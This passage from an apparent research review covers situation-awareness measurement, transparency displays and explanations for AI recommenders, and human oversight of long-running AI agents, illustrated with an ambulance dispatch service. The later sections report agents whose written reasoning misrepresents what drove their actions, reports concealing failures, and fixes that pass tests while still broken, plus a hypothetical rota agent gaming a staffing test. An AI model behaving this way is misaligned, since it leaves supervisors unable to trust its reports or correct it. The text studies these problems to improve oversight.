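Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, which drew on 243 studies, compared how often the methods detected differences in awareness, such as those between novices and experts. She put this sensitivity at 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM. The comparison favours the method she invented, and its scoring is flawed. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that she counted a paper as showing sensitivity if at least one of its results was significant, however many others it reported. A SAGAT study that analyses each question separately may have more chances to find one. SAGAT may well be the most sensitive method, but its 30-point lead over SPAM is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

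Self-rating is much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the operator rates ten aspects of her experience from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern the demands on her attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was), four concern the attention she had available (such as how alert she was and how much capacity she had to spare) and three concern her understanding (the quantity and quality of her information and how familiar the situation was). Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the formula:

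SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

*U* is the total for understanding, *D* for demand and *S* for supply. Suppose that on a quiet night the operator's ratings add up to 16 for understanding, 6 for demand and 20 for supply. Her score is 16 − (6 − 20), or 30. On a busy night she understands just as much and has as much attention available, but demand rises to 18, so her score falls to 18. The lower SART score implies worse awareness, although she would answer every factual question equally well. None of the ten items mentions the AI system, so she could score highly while knowing nothing about it.

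A 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley found that self-ratings diverge from factual probes. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that a few studies found a moderate correlation between SART and the probes, but most found no significant one. Endsley explains that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. People may also rate their awareness higher after things have turned out well. Self-rating is a poor way to find operators who are out of the loop, because they often don't know what they have missed. The two measures do sometimes agree. In a study by Wattearachchi and colleagues, SAGAT and SART scores were correlated among 31 people who guided a swarm of 20 simulated robots. Comparing the measures can be useful when they disagree. An operator who rates herself highly but scores 11% on questions about the system is more worrying than one who knows she is lost, because the second is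 more likely to ask for help.

A trained observer can rate the operator's awareness instead, which avoids the operator's own bias. Observer ratings are common in healthcare, and some score a whole team. But an observer sees only what people do, so an operator who approves a good assignment after checking it looks much the same as one who approves it without reading it.

Eye trackers show whether an operator looked at a piece of information. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) used one to record people who followed a language model's guidance through a simulated rescue, on the reasoning that two people can perform equally well with different effort and strategies. But an operator can look at the right number and fail to understand it. Endsley and Kiris found that automation reduced level 2 awareness (comprehension) while leaving level 1 (perception) intact, and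 eye tracking alone might miss that loss.

Brain signals are a newer option. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, compared them with SAGAT scores on a simulator task like the one Smith and colleagues used. An index of engagement from EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, predicted awareness even after accounting for workload, task difficulty and performance. A technique that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain did not. Participants' SAGAT scores were about half as high when they only monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves.

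Smith and colleagues tried to predict operators' awareness scores from six kinds of sensor. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, their best model of overall awareness reached 0.41 with all six sensors, and a model with only EEG and eye tracking reached 0.48. They cautioned that their simpler models might not yet be useful for intervening during real work. The models may also predict less accurately for a new operator, because the researchers always trained them on other trials by the same people they were tested on. In any case, a headset could at most warn a supervisor that the operator's awareness is probably low, without showing what she believes, for example that vehicle 7's position is live.

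### Does awareness predict performance?

There is little reason to measure awareness if it is unrelated to how well people do their jobs. One objection to Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, mentioned in the first section, is that it counted only positive and significant results. To measure how much difference this makes, Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers she had used and collected all 241 correlations between awareness and performance that those papers reported in detail.

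Statistical significance was a poor filter because most of the studies were small. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.27 to pass the looser of Endsley's two thresholds. Weaker correlations were excluded, so the average was bound to be fairly high. Her other measure counted a paper as fully predictive if any one of its results was significant. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant, and a paper with three tests has a 79% chance of at least one significant result.

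The filter removed 124 of the 241 correlations. Endsley's average was 0.46, while the average of all reported correlations was 0.29. The share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, found by squaring the correlation, therefore falls from about 21% to about 8%. The correlations also varied so much that a comparable result could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66. In addition, 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 results without giving figures, mostly because they were not significant, so even 0.29 may be too high.

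Endsley applied the filter because, as she rightly argued, not all awareness is relevant to all performance. Knowing the fuel level should not help a pilot answer the radio faster, and an average that includes such pairs will understate how much awareness matters where it is relevant. But she identified the relevant pairs by whether they were statistically significant, which assumes the conclusion. In a fair test, the researcher would name the relevant pairs before looking at the results.

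*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis, covers 87 studies from 2000 to 2024. Its 265 effect sizes cover influences on awareness as well as performance. It reports a moderate positive association between awareness and performance, which fits the lower figure better than the higher one. Awareness seems to help on average, but a team that improves its operators' awareness scores cannot assume that their performance will improve much, or at all.

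A more basic criticism is that the concept is circular. An investigator might say that a crew made a mistake because it had lost situation awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence of that loss. In Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Billings drew on the psychologist John Flach to warn against explaining errors this way. Defenders of the concept reply that awareness can be measured separately from performance. A freeze probe compares a person's answers with the state of the world, so an operator can score badly and still perform well, or score well and still make a bad decision. I don't think this is circular, as long as someone actually measured awareness before the outcome.

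Endsley replies that awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since people can understand a situation and still choose badly. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe an example from her work in which pilots in a new fighter aircraft had better awareness but still performed suboptimally on missions, because they had not fully adapted their tactics and the performance measures did not suit combat. This explanation is plausible, but it invites a different complaint, that nothing could refute the theory, because someone can blame the tactics whenever performance doesn't rise with awareness.

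The solution is to make narrower predictions in advance. The ambulance service could predict that operators who know that vehicle 7's position is out of date will overrule assignments that depend on it more often than operators who don't know. It could also predict that this knowledge will not affect how they handle silent calls. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, and that would be evidence about the display, the training or the concept itself.

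### When the agent works for hours

All of these methods assume that the task is fairly short and that the operator follows it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) predicted that awareness would become both harder and more important to measure as automation and AI spread. Suppose the ambulance service asks an AI agent to rework next month's rota. The agent spends six hours reading leave requests, messaging crews and editing the shared schedule, and a supervisor checks on it occasionally.

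An experimenter could easily pause the agent, since it is software, but crews would go on replying to its messages. The supervisor is harder to pause, because she may be doing something else and have no display to blank. Random pauses would also be inefficient. Twelve pauses in 24 minutes of flying will catch participants at many moments that matter, but six hours of rota work may contain only two such moments, for example when the agent cancels someone's leave. Pausing just before those moments would warn the supervisor that something is about to happen.

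Writing the questions is also a problem, because a task analysis starts from decisions that the researcher can list beforehand, and an agent that chooses its own sub-tasks may create decisions that nobody listed. The experimenter could write questions from the agent's log while the work is paused, but would have to read and understand the log first.

Some questions about an agent have no simple answer key. Level 1 answers can be checked against the log of what the agent did. Level 2 answers are harder to check, because any reasons the agent wrote down may not be the ones that produced its choice. For level 3, the experimenter could run 20 copies of the agent forward from the same point and find that 14 cancel the leave and 6 ask the supervisor first. "What will it do next?" would then have no single right answer, so the experimenter would have to ask the supervisor how likely a cancellation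 is and score her on how close she comes to 70%.

Finally, it is not clear that the supervisor should be able to answer from memory. SAGAT blanks the display because a pilot needs to keep track of the situation in her head, but a supervisor doesn't need to memorize six hours of rota edits. She needs to be able to find out what the agent has changed, and why, before a mistake causes serious problems. SPAM's approach is probably the better starting point, which here would mean leaving the log open, asking her whether the agent has cancelled anyone's leave, and timing how long she takes to find the right answer.

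## Which displays and explanations help an operator understand an AI system?

If operators keep failing the same questions in freeze probes, the ambulance service has two remedies. One is transparency, which means showing on screen, while the system runs, what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The other is explanation, which means telling people, usually afterward, why the system produced a particular output or why it behaves as it does.

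The National Academies, drawing on Endsley's work, argue that transparency keeps the operator's situation model up to date, while explanation mostly improves her mental model. If the screen shows at 21:47 that vehicle 7's position is six minutes old, she can act on that immediately, perhaps by radioing the crew. If a trainer shows her the next morning that the system avoids vehicles whose shifts are about to end, that can only help with later decisions. The National Academies committee expected operators in fast-moving work to rely mainly on the display, because people can't absorb long explanations when they are busy. When there is more time, as in planning next month's rota, an explanation can inform the decision itself.

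Displays and explanations overlap in practice. A line on the screen that gives the reason for a recommendation is an explanation shown in real time, and many experiments on transparency are about lines like that.

### What to show

The best-known scheme for deciding what a display should show is the SAT model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an agent's display would have to contain to support each of Endsley's three levels of awareness.

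| SAT level | What the display shows | In the ambulance control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, plans and proposed actions | "Proposing vehicle 7 for Mill Road. Waiting for your approval." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | "Vehicle 4 is closer, but its shift ends in ten minutes." |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Arrival in 8 to 13 minutes. No free vehicle in the north for about 25 minutes afterwards." |

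The operator in the earlier freeze probe thought the system preferred vehicle 7 because it was closer, and she would have learned from the level 2 line that this was wrong. The wide range at level 3 comes from the out-of-date position, so she can see that the position matters without working out how.

Chen and colleagues point out that the levels of a display need not build on one another as Endsley's levels of awareness do. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Reasons are most useful when she has information that the system lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews the Army's experiments with the model, gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints when the operator knows that one of them doesn't matter. If the crew of vehicle 4 has just agreed to stay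 late, the ambulance operator can see from the level 2 line that the system's reason no longer holds, and send the closer vehicle.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make people trust a system more, since trust should fall if the display reveals that the system is unreliable. They wanted operators to accept proposals when they are right and override them when they are wrong, so an experiment has to count both. They also list an outcome in which the operator correctly rejects a bad proposal but replaces it with another bad one. This can happen when a display gives her reason to doubt the choice of vehicle 7 but doesn't help her choose a better vehicle.

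### From the operator's decisions to the screen

The SAT model sorts information into types but leaves the designer to choose what belongs on a particular screen. Endsley's approach to this, awareness-oriented design, starts by analysing the operator's goals, moves on to the display, and ends by measuring awareness. For the decision whether to accept vehicle 7, the steps might be:

1. List what the operator needs to know, using the same goal-directed task analysis that produces freeze-probe questions.
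2. Group the information by decision. Control rooms often group it by source, with vehicles on one screen, calls on another and the AI system's status on a third, which leaves the operator to collect the pieces.
3. Show what the data mean. At 50 km/h a vehicle can travel 5 km in six minutes, so a circle on the map showing where vehicle 7 could be by now is more useful than a timestamp.
4. Show what will happen next, for example how long the north will be without cover if she accepts.
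5. Keep an overview of the whole city visible, so that she notices if a different call becomes more important.
6. Run freeze probes with the new display, find the questions that operators still get wrong, and revise it.

In steps 3 and 4, the machine does calculations that the operator would otherwise do. Chen and colleagues suggested this to offset the extra reading that transparency requires. They also described displays that replace text with familiar visual properties. For example, the size of an icon on a map might show how soon a vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity might show how well the vehicle's equipment suits the job.

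The National Academies listed as an open question whether systems should show transparency information continuously, in sequence or only when the operator asks.

### Experiments with planning agents and robots

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the experiment that did most to support the SAT model. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level of transparency because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

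When the display added the agent's reasons to its plans, participants' correct use of its recommendations rose by 11% and their correct rejections by 12%. When it also added projections and uncertainty, correct use rose by only 2% more, but correct rejections rose by another 14%. Neither response time nor workload increased. Participants improved mostly at catching errors, which is what an operator needs when her system is usually right. However, they had the information they needed to catch these errors. A dispatch system that misjudges strokes because of its training data may give reasons for its errors that look sensible.

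Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface that showed uncertainty separately from the other projections. People again performed best when the display showed everything, but this time they took longer to respond, apparently because they were reading more. Whether transparency slows people down may therefore depend on fairly small differences in layout.

Another Army experiment measured awareness directly. Participants watched for threats in a simulated infantry mission while keeping track of a robot that carried the squad's supplies. Each used four versions of the robot's display. In freeze probes, they understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed the robot's projections as well as its reasons. The effects were modest: the display version accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Information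 about uncertainty didn't improve awareness further, and workload didn't rise.

More detail can also do harm. In a third set of experiments, participants guided a convoy while doing several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One version gave no reason. Another gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, and participants who saw it were less complacent and chose better routes. The most detailed version also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. Participants who saw this version did about as badly as those given no reason, but reported more trust than those given only the short reason.

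The probable cause is that an hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have lifted. The operator needs to know how old vehicle 7's position is, but "six minutes old" could confuse her in the same way unless the display also shows what that age implies. In a second RoboLeader experiment, where participants already had information about both routes, the agent's reasons helped little and seemed to hurt the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency.

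### Explanations that slow experts down

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured awareness and performance separately. A person and a software agent worked together on a house in the game Minecraft. The agent collected and crafted materials, and only the person could build. The agent chose its actions with small decision trees, in which the answer to each question about the situation leads to another question or to an action. One version of the screen showed nothing about the agent's decisions, another showed its current decision in a short phrase, and a third showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

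In the awareness study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. The game froze every two minutes so they could answer questions. The version made no difference to what people perceived, probably because everyone could already see the agent's view of the game. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, and the tree also improved people's predictions of what the agent would do.

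In the teaming study, the researchers timed 30 people as they built the house themselves. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. The tree, which had produced the best awareness, didn't help the novices. The 17 experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the screen showed the agent's guess about what they were doing as well as its own decisions.

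Paleja and colleagues think that the experts already understood the agent well enough, so reading about it only took time. This is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers divided people into experts and novices after seeing how fast they built alone. The agent was also cooperative by design and speed was the only measure of performance, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether explanations help people catch bad decisions, the benefit that matters most in an ambulance control room. The result suggests that experienced operators should be able to hide the reason for an ordinary assignment. The system could still show the reason when it passes over the vehicle that most operators would send.

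### Showing the situation before the recommendation

Operators can also judge a recommendation without an explanation of the system's reasoning if they can see the situation for themselves. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with 90 people in each of two experiments. Participants looked at charts of a proposed trajectory and gave a verdict, then saw the verdict of an "AI Mission Computer" and could change their minds. Before seeing the charts, some participants saw the satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry, others saw the same information and answered questions about it, and a control group got neither.

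In the first experiment, the computer was always right. Before seeing its verdict, people who had seen the context reached the same one 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not. In the second experiment, the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, but participants were not told this. When it was wrong, people with more context were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it, though even those with the most context did so about 40% of the time. People with more context also reported more effort and mental demand.

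Srivastava and colleagues attribute this benefit to the order in which people see the information, but every group judged the trajectory before seeing the computer's verdict. The groups differed in how much they knew. The control group also lacked the weather data, without which they could hardly have worked out when the computer failed. The results therefore show that people catch more errors when they can see the relevant facts. This is less surprising but still useful, because it works even for a system whose reasoning nobody can read. The ambulance service could show the call notes and the map first and the proposed vehicle a few seconds later, but it would have to decide whether a cardiac arrest allows for that delay.

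### New screens and training reviews

Studies since 2025 have looked at where and when people should get information about a machine. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared augmented-reality glasses with a mobile phone. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in an obstructed room that simulated a collapsed building. The robot searched for places that needed help, and the participants followed it from one to the next. Both devices gave the same information, but the glasses drew the robot's location and path onto the room. The task paused three times while participants answered questions about the robot and about hazards such as a remote-controlled car crossing their path.

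The glasses improved perception of the robot but not comprehension or prediction, and they made no significant difference to awareness of the surroundings. The gain in perception came mainly from one question about where the robot was, which 13 of the 15 people with glasses answered correctly, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. Eye tracking suggested that the benefit was narrow because people with glasses spent less time looking at the map but used much of the time saved to look at the virtual graphics instead of the room. They felt less distracted by the interface but were no better at noticing hazards. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

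Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested explanations given after a mission. Their 66 participants supervised two simulated ground vehicles, reviewed their own performance with a trainer, and then did a similar mission. For a third of them, the review used a replay that marked hazards and the vehicle's level of autonomy in colour and showed the participant's control inputs. The others saw an ordinary screen recording or heard only a spoken description.

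Performance rose after the review in all three groups, but nobody did the second mission without a review, so practice alone might explain the improvement. The review format made no significant difference to performance or awareness. Awareness scores rose by 19% with the special replay, 10% with the recording and 20% with speech alone. The researchers emphasise that among people who began with low awareness, scores rose by 72% with the replay, 22% with the recording and 42% with speech. But those groups had only about nine people each and the difference was not statistically significant, so the result justifies another experiment at most. These findings give a service that can afford only a trainer and a conversation little reason to buy a replay system.

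### Does it help to show how confident the system is?

Displayed confidence should help an operator decide where to direct her attention. Suppose that the dispatch system handles 100 calls and shows 90% confidence on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. If those figures are accurate, it will make about 7 errors in the first group and 12 in the second. Suppose also that the operator has time to check 30 calls and recognises every error in the calls she checks. If she picks 30 calls at random, she will catch about 6 of the 19 errors. If she checks the 30 low-confidence calls, she will catch about 12.

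The other 7 errors are labeled 90%, and she may be less likely to notice them than if the screen had shown no figure. The display also depends on calibration, the match between the system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If it shows 90% for strokes and gets half of them wrong, the figure draws her attention away from the calls she should check.

Experiments have found that showing uncertainty can help operators, but the drawbacks vary. In Mercado's study, the level that included uncertainty raised correct rejections much more than correct acceptances, as the example would predict. A 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues found that people identified targets better when an automated classifier showed its uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, but they took longer and had a higher workload. The National Academies cite a 2019 experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which uncertainty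 information made people better at taking over from an automated system but also increased their workload.

Operators may not like the information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface built on the SAT model, found that people performed better when the interface showed uncertainty but seemed to consider it less usable. So an ambulance service, for example, shouldn't choose its display by asking operators which one they prefer. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that adding uncertainty didn't raise trust any further. This isn't a reason to hide uncertainty, because operators should sometimes trust a system less when it is uncertain.

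The way a system presents its confidence matters too. Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that it significantly changed how long people took to decide. In a 1990 study by Selcon, people took longer when the system's confidence in its recommendations was high, perhaps because it is harder to choose between two options that both look good. For the ambulance operator, "vehicle 7, 91%; vehicle 2, 89%" could be worse than a display that names one vehicle and adds that another would do almost as well. All of this work predates the spread of conversational AI systems, which can express doubt in sentences as well as figures, so it can't show how operators respond to doubt expressed in sentences.

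### Do the benefits hold across studies?

Reviews disagree about whether transparency helps operators. According to the National Academies, a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues found significant support for the claim that transparency reduces out-of-the-loop problems. Other reviews have also tended to be favourable, reporting that transparency helps people use automation more accurately without deciding more slowly or feeling a higher workload. But Rajabiyazdi considered those narrative reviews inadequate and pooled the results statistically in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. Its analysis of ten studies did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

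These findings are compatible. A narrative review can report that many studies found some benefit, while a meta-analysis estimates the average effect and whether a similar new study would probably find it too. If ten studies don't establish an average benefit, there may still be one. "Transparency" also covers displays as different as a phrase about fog, a decision tree and a map of projected outcomes, so an average across them doesn't reveal much about any of them.

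The evidence is most favourable on awareness and on accepting good advice while rejecting bad advice. It is mixed on workload and speed. Mercado and colleagues found that neither got worse, Stowers and colleagues found slower responses, and Helldin and colleagues found both higher workload and slower responses. Some of this variation is probably due to the task. Of the seven influences examined in the 2026 meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. A display that works for convoy routes may fail in a control room, so the ambulance service would have to test its own.

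The RoboLeader experiments and the results from Paleja's experts give some support to critics who worry about clutter. The National Academies mention a related complaint about explanations, which other researchers have called soliloquies because they give the system's entire reasoning to someone who wanted one fact. Designers can reply that these problems call for careful selection of information, and that well-integrated displays need not add work. But designers can't know in advance which details will be clutter, as the one detail added by the RoboLeader team shows, so their reply holds only if someone measures the result.

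### Explanations that earn trust they don't deserve

People may trust a system more because it gives explanations, whatever the explanations contain. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. This may be partly because people judge expertise by how someone speaks. A system that uses the vocabulary of a pilot or an ambulance dispatcher can gain the trust people give to members of that profession before anyone has checked its reasoning.

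The experiments show that trust and performance don't always improve together. All of Paleja's participants tended to rate the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations, although it didn't make novices faster and slowed experts down. Daronnat and colleagues (2022) found that level 1 explanations improved task performance, while level 2 explanations increased trust. If an AI supplier reports only that users trust its system more with explanations, that is very little evidence that the explanations improve performance.

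Suppose that the dispatch system proposes a good assignment for 80 of 100 calls. When the system gives no reasons, the operator accepts 72 of the 80 good assignments and 12 of the 20 bad ones. When it gives reasons, she accepts 78 of the good ones and 17 of the bad ones. She now accepts 95 assignments instead of 84, and she might well say that she trusts the system more. She rejects 6 fewer good assignments but accepts 5 more bad ones. If she finds a suitable vehicle whenever she rejects a bad assignment, whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each mistake is. Rejecting a good assignment might delay the response by a minute, and accepting a bad one might cause a death.

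### Explanations that don't match the computation

The reasons an AI system displays may also be false. Since a neural network has no list of rules to display, developers often use a second program to produce the explanation. One common tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the system responds to each, and fits a simple model to the responses. Another, SHAP, divides the system's output among the inputs by calculating how much each one adds on average.

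For example, suppose the dispatch system rates an average call as 20% likely to be urgent. The rating is 60% if the system is given only that the caller has chest pain, 10% if it is given only that the caller is young, and 40% if it is given both. Chest pain adds 40 points when SHAP considers it first and 30 when SHAP considers it after age, so its share is the average, 35. Youth takes off 10 or 20 points, depending on the order, so its share is −15. Together they account for the change from 20% to 40%. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so practical tools usually estimate the result.

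Srivastava and colleagues object that such methods are unstable, because a small change in a case can produce a very different explanation, and that they are unsuitable for urgent decisions. Even a stable explanation of this kind describes how the output varies with the inputs, but not the steps that produced it. An operator who reads "35 points for chest pain" may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system reasons about heart attacks as a paramedic would.

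One way to avoid misleading explanations is to use a model simple enough to show directly. Paleja and colleagues did this, so their decision tree accurately described the agent's choices, but this approach limits how capable the system can be if simple models do the job less well. Another is to show the system's inputs and predicted outcomes, which people can check against the world, and to give reasons sparingly. A third is to test the reasons before operators see them by changing one input at a time and rerunning the system, as an experimenter would to check the answers to a freeze probe.

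The problem also limits how far the experiments apply to learned systems. Researchers fixed the Mars computer's verdicts in advance and designed the Minecraft agent's decision trees by hand. Mercado's planning agent was also a simulation. The reasons and facts that people saw were therefore accurate, or at least under the experimenters' control. The results show that operators can benefit from a true, well-chosen reason, particularly when they know something that the system doesn't. The experiments didn't test what happens when a learned system gives a convincing reason that had no part in its decision, and an operator with forty open calls has no time to check it.

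## How can people keep track of AI agents that work for hours or in large numbers?

Most of the displays in those experiments explained one proposal at a time. An AI agent that spends six hours reworking next month's ambulance rota takes hundreds of steps, most of which it never proposes to the supervisor. Such an agent is usually a language model that plans a task, uses tools such as e-mail and spreadsheets, and decides what to do next from the results. Working this way makes all three levels of awareness harder for the supervisor to maintain.

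At level 1, there is too much to perceive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its changes of plan and the content it produces. Together these form the agent's trace. Suppose the rota agent writes a trace of 90,000 words in six hours. At 240 words a minute, the supervisor would need more than six hours to read it, so she would fall behind even if she did nothing else.

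At level 2, a person may read the trace without understanding it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing." The trace can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

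Level 3 awareness, the ability to predict what an agent will do, suffers because the agent revises its plan when a step fails. The plan the supervisor read at nine may not describe what the agent is doing at eleven. The finishing time is also hard to predict. One of Pu's interviewees said that a task might take "within five seconds, or like an hour", which makes it difficult to decide whether to stay and watch.

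The agent's speed also limits what the supervisor can do with any awareness she has. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help when an agent takes irreversible actions. If the supervisor notices at noon that the agent has told six paramedics their leave is cancelled, she can stop the agent but can't unsend the messages.

When several agents work together, people also need to follow what the agents pass to each other. The ambulance service might use one agent for leave, one for shifts and one for messages to crews, and one agent may fail to pass on information that another needs. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 20 agents form 190. A supervisor who understands each agent's work may still miss that the shifts agent never received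 information about a paramedic's maternity leave.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current ways of building and deploying agents weaken human oversight. They report no new experiment, so their argument depends on its premises and on the research they cite to support them.

One argument is that someone has to supervise agents while they run. Developers can't test every sequence of actions beforehand, because an agent is useful precisely when nobody has to specify the sequence, and people who check only the final output miss some errors. This argument is convincing for actions that can't be undone. It is weaker for a draft rota that the agent hasn't sent to anyone, since the supervisor could review it at the end and would lose only some time if it had mistakes.

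Another premise of Mitchell and colleagues is that users have to oversee agents with little help. A user who wants a finished rota also has to grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. AI companies do offer controls, and Mitchell and colleagues note that Anthropic emphasises instructions at the start and check-ins that the agent initiates. They object that a person can't oversee an agent well if she sees only what it brings up.

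Mitchell and colleagues then claim that long use of automated systems erodes the abilities that oversight requires, such as vigilance, critical thinking and skill at the underlying task. Bainbridge's irony of automation, described earlier, supports part of this. The newer evidence is less direct. Much of it concerns chatbots and other forms of automation, and one of the studies they rely on measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a supervisor will notice a wrongly cancelled holiday. I also think their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is too strong. If the cause is a lack of practice, a supervisor who drafts one rota in four by hand should keep much of her skill, and they recommend exercises of this kind.

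The last premise is a feedback loop. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and they evaluate agents partly by how often users approve of the result. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count her approval as success, they may train the next version to produce more such summaries, which are easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't report a case of it. A developer could avoid it by checking a sample of approvals against an independent review before training on them.

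They reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, so the user has to follow its process as well as judge its result. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and cite a finding that training models to reason better made them invent or misreport tools more often. Later models might not have that fault, so their first answer is better.

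Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that no interface gives a supervisor expertise she lacks or relieves the tiredness of a long session. Employers have to address these problems through training, breaks and the choice of who supervises.

The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Agents may still become reliable enough to do particular tasks without supervision, but for now an ambulance service has to decide how to supervise the agents it has.

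### What people notice when they supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Some took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its automated tests or assuming that the agent would follow its plan.

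These shortcuts save time and will often work, but each can fail. Tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and other researchers have found agent-written fixes that passed the tests but were still broken. The rota agent could pass a test for two paramedics on every shift by cancelling people's leave. Mitchell and colleagues also argue from these interviews that developers can lose touch with code they didn't write and then struggle to fix even simple problems in it.

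In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood an agent's finished work. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks that an agent had carried out, such as screening job applicants' CVs or sorting customer reviews. In half of the sessions they had only a chat window with the original request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the output. After these sessions, they correctly answered 57% of questions about how the agent had done the task. Every run contained an error, either in the request or in the agent's work, and they correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in only 7 of 23 sessions.

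One participant said he saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results, and assumed that the agent had done the job. He compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each line. That is sensible with a bank, which has a long record of adding up correctly, but a new agent may produce output that looks just as orderly without a record to justify the same trust.

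Watching an agent live also has problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, on sites built to include 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data, a fee that appears late or a false claim that stock is running out. People either used the sites alone or supervised an agent they could take over from at any time.

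Supervision helped people and agents avoid the manipulation more often, but it also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed the manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when using the site themselves. The interviews suggest a cause for this modest gap. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent selected, or at the one browser tab it opened, and missed the alternatives. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

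The screen showed the agent's text on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest item. Working out what the agent was doing and why took effort that participants could have put into looking at the website, so agent awareness, in the terms of the first section, competed with awareness of the task.

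The agents in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to trick. The attention problem depends less on the agent's ability. A supervisor who follows the rota agent from shift to shift will see the shifts it changes but may never look at a weekend it left unstaffed.

### Summaries in layers

If a trace is too long to read, one remedy is to shorten it and let the supervisor open the parts that matter. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, built a system that does this for agents that analyse data. (This is Wei-Hao Chen's group, not the Army researchers behind the SAT model.) A second AI system reads the agent's trace as it grows, divides it into stages and describes each stage at five levels of detail. For the rota agent, one stage might look like this:

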